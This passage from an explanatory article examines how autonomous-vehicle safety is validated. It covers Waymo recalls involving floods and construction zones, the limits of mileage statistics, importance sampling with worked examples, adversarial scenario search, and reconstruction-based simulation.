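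That feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo knows of no resulting collisions, but its cars received 12 citations. It had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November and decided on the recall in December.

The third began on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt. The car detected the hazard but either underestimated the danger or prioritized progress over stopping. This failure resembles that of the planners that describe a pedestrian in the lane and then brake too little.

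Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles in May while still working on a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that remedy. The restriction protects passengers by reducing how often the cars encounter floods, without changing the cars' sensitivity to them.

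The fourth recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the software may have failed to recognise the zone, ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of it, or both.

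DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column, points out that the two causes lie in different parts of the system, though their results look alike. Better sign recognition does not help a car that has detected the cones but plans a path between them. Waymo's update addressed both causes and also made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, without waiting for certainty.

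### How a good average can include a blind spot

These failures are compatible with the crash statistics. Suppose a car meets a certain hazard once in 10 million miles and misses it every time, a sensitivity of zero, and one miss in ten injures somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would meet the hazard about 27 times and cause two or three injury crashes. Waymo's total would rise from 183 to about 186, and its advantage over human drivers would fall from 82.1% to 81.9%.

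To measure sensitivity, researchers have to count encounters instead of miles. The rule of three still applies, so if a fleet has met a hazard n times without missing it, the miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the cars react at least 99% of the time therefore takes about 300 encounters without a miss. If the hazard appears once per 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles.

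Even this assumes that each encounter is an independent test. The recall report on construction zones describes 13 entries on just three days. Unlike human drivers, cars with identical software tend to make the same mistake at a confusing row of cones, so one failure makes another more likely. Statistically, the 13 entries are closer to three events, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. For the same reason, 300 safe trips past one well-marked set of roadworks are weak evidence about the next set.

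### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

A simulator can produce in an afternoon more dangerous encounters than a fleet meets in years. To turn the simulated crashes into a real-world rate, developers can weight them, as they can when they train a system on added hazards. This is called importance sampling:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

- n is the number of simulated runs, and xᵢ is the scenario in run i.
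- c(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.
- p(xᵢ) is the probability of that scenario on real roads.
- q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 passes, and the car fails to stop in 20% of those cases. The true crash rate is 2 in 100,000 passes. A developer who simulates 10,000 ordinary passes has an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

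Now the developer makes the pedestrian step out in half of the runs. In 1,000 runs she does so about 500 times, and the car hits her about 100 times. Each of these crashes gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

which is the true rate. The typical error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

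This method does reduce the number of runs needed, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on p, the developer's assumption about how often pedestrians step out. If they step out three times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the error.

A missing scenario is worse than one with the wrong probability. Suppose a chain hangs across the road on one in 50,000 passes, and the car always drives into it. This adds another 2 crashes per 100,000 passes and doubles the true rate. If the simulator has no chains, both p and q are zero for them, and they add nothing to the sum. A million runs would then produce a very narrow confidence interval around half the true rate.

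### Searching for failures

In the example with the pedestrian, the developer already knew which event to make more common. With dozens of road users, it is much harder to tell which combinations of movements are dangerous. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones:

1. Describe a scenario with a few numbers, such as the distance at which a pedestrian appears and her walking speed.
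2. Run a random selection and record how close the car came to hitting her in each.
3. Create new scenarios by slightly changing those with the smallest gaps.
4. Repeat until the car crashes, then explore around the crash to find where the failures begin and end.

A search that is rewarded for any crash soon finds a pedestrian who sprints out two metres ahead of the bumper. No car could avoid her, so the result is useless for improving the software. A better score rewards the search only for crashes that an ideal driver, braking at once and as hard as the road allows, would have avoided.

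The search shows that a failure exists, but not how common it is. If it finds 500 crashes, they may all be variations of one situation that occurs once in a century. To estimate a rate, the developer still has to weight the failures in each situation by the probability p of that situation.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained the simulated vehicles around the test car to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. This is hard because nearly every moment of a drive is irrelevant to safety. If a drive has 1,000 steps and another vehicle could cause a crash in only five of them, the other 995 mostly add noise to the training. They removed the uncritical steps, joined the rest together and trained on those, which is why they call the method dense.

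The trained vehicles behave normally most of the time and attack when this is likely to expose a weakness. Because the software records how much more often they attack than real drivers would, it can weight each crash by p/q to estimate the ordinary crash rate. Feng and colleagues reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

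The values for p came from a model of normal driving built from recorded traffic. The method can therefore discover dangerous combinations of manoeuvres that no engineer had thought of, which is an advantage over hand-written scenarios. But a flood lies outside the model because it isn't a manoeuvre by another vehicle, so the search can't find it and the crash rate doesn't include crashes it causes.

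Training on a known failure can also create new ones. DoNews describes 2026 research by Feng Shuo, now at Tsinghua University, and a University of Michigan team on a "seesaw effect," in which training makes a system safer in some scenarios and less safe in others. The column also reports that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles for inappropriate hard braking that led to collisions and injuries. After each repair, developers therefore need to repeat the old tests, including those in which the car should not brake.

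### Dangerous versions of safe scenes

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from recorded scenes that ended safely and look for the one road user whose behaviour kept them safe. For vehicles whose paths cross, their method calculates a danger score:

danger score = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5)

A car that would reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, scores 5. A car with the same relative speed that would arrive 4.5 seconds after it scores 2. The method picks the first car and evaluates what would have happened if that car hadn't waited.

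A learned traffic model then generates new paths for all road users. During generation, the software guides the chosen car towards the crossing point and reduces the difference in arrival times. It does not guide the other road users, but they can react to the chosen car.

In longer simulations, 22.7% of the scenes ended in a collision, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method. The paths also stayed closer to the recorded ones, with an average distance of 1.88 metres instead of 2.09. Jing and colleagues take this closeness as a sign of realism, and it does make absurd manoeuvres less likely. But it doesn't show how often a real driver would fail to wait, so the 22.7% measures how well the method finds dangerous situations and can't be used as a crash rate. The method also changes only road users who were in the recording, for example by making a patient driver impatient, so it can't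 add a hazard such as a chain across an empty road.

### How far simulated results carry over

All these methods rely on the simulated car failing where the real one would. Researchers have mostly checked this by comparing one kind of simulation with another.

NAVSIM's second version uses pseudo-simulation. It scores the plan for a recorded moment, then gives the planner artificial images from nearby positions the car might have reached, and scores its plans from those positions too. It gives more weight to positions close to where the first plan would have led. This tests whether the planner can recover from a small error, without a full closed-loop simulation.

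In a September 2026 talk summarised by KE:SAI, Andreas Geiger reported that pseudo-simulation scores correlate far better with closed-loop performance than open-loop measures do. The advantage over the best open-loop measure is more modest. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) found that pseudo-simulation scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores between planners, compared with 70% for the best open-loop measure. The closed-loop scores also came from a simulator, so the result doesn't establish a link with performance on real roads.

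Such a correlation is also based on averages, so it can be high even if the benchmark contains almost no hazards, because planners that steer smoothly and keep their lane do well in both tests. It therefore doesn't rule out the finding by Theodoridis and colleagues that planners reacted less to obstacles as their NAVSIM scores rose.

Simulations built from real drives look more like the road. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. Software can then show the street from positions the recording car never occupied, but the recording constrains the picture less as the simulated car moves further from the original route. In the reconstructed scenes that Cercola and colleagues used, about one run in four ended in a front collision before they added an obstacle. Some of those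 crashes may come from flaws in the reconstruction, in which case the simulated failure rate would be too high.

World Engine, from Li Hongyang's team at the University of Hong Kong with Huawei and Tsinghua University, uses reconstruction for training as well as testing. DoNews reports that it finds dangerous scenes in driving logs, rebuilds them so that a planner can drive in them, and varies the traffic. The planner then learns by trial and error. According to the KE:SAI summary, this reduced collisions by 45%, a gain that would otherwise have required about 14 times as much ordinary training data.

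If a planner crashed in 20 of 100 test scenes before this training, a 45% reduction would leave 11 crashes. This large gain supports training on dangerous moments instead of just collecting more miles. But the method starts from hazards in the logs. If a car mistakenly entered a construction zone, developers could create hundreds of exercises from that one mistake by varying the cones, the car's speed and the surrounding traffic. They could do this only after a car had recorded such a zone or somebody had thought to build one.

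Worlds generated by a world model need the most checking, because a model trained on ordinary driving may generate a safe ending for a dangerous scene. An importance-sampling estimate would then count that run as c = 0, and the weight could not correct the error because it would be multiplied by zero.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations give some evidence about deaths long before the fleet has driven a billion miles, but they cover only situations in which people fail. A human driver is unlikely to pass a stopped school bus in order to get out of its way, so that error would not appear in the test.

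Developers can check a simulator's crash rates against real-world rates when real crashes are common enough. From Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, they could estimate the true rate to within about 21%, using the formula that Kalra and Paddock used. If the simulator's prediction fell outside that range, they would know that something was wrong. For the seven injury crashes with pedestrians, the margin is about 74%. The recall report describes only one event on a flooded fast road, which is too few for this kind of check.
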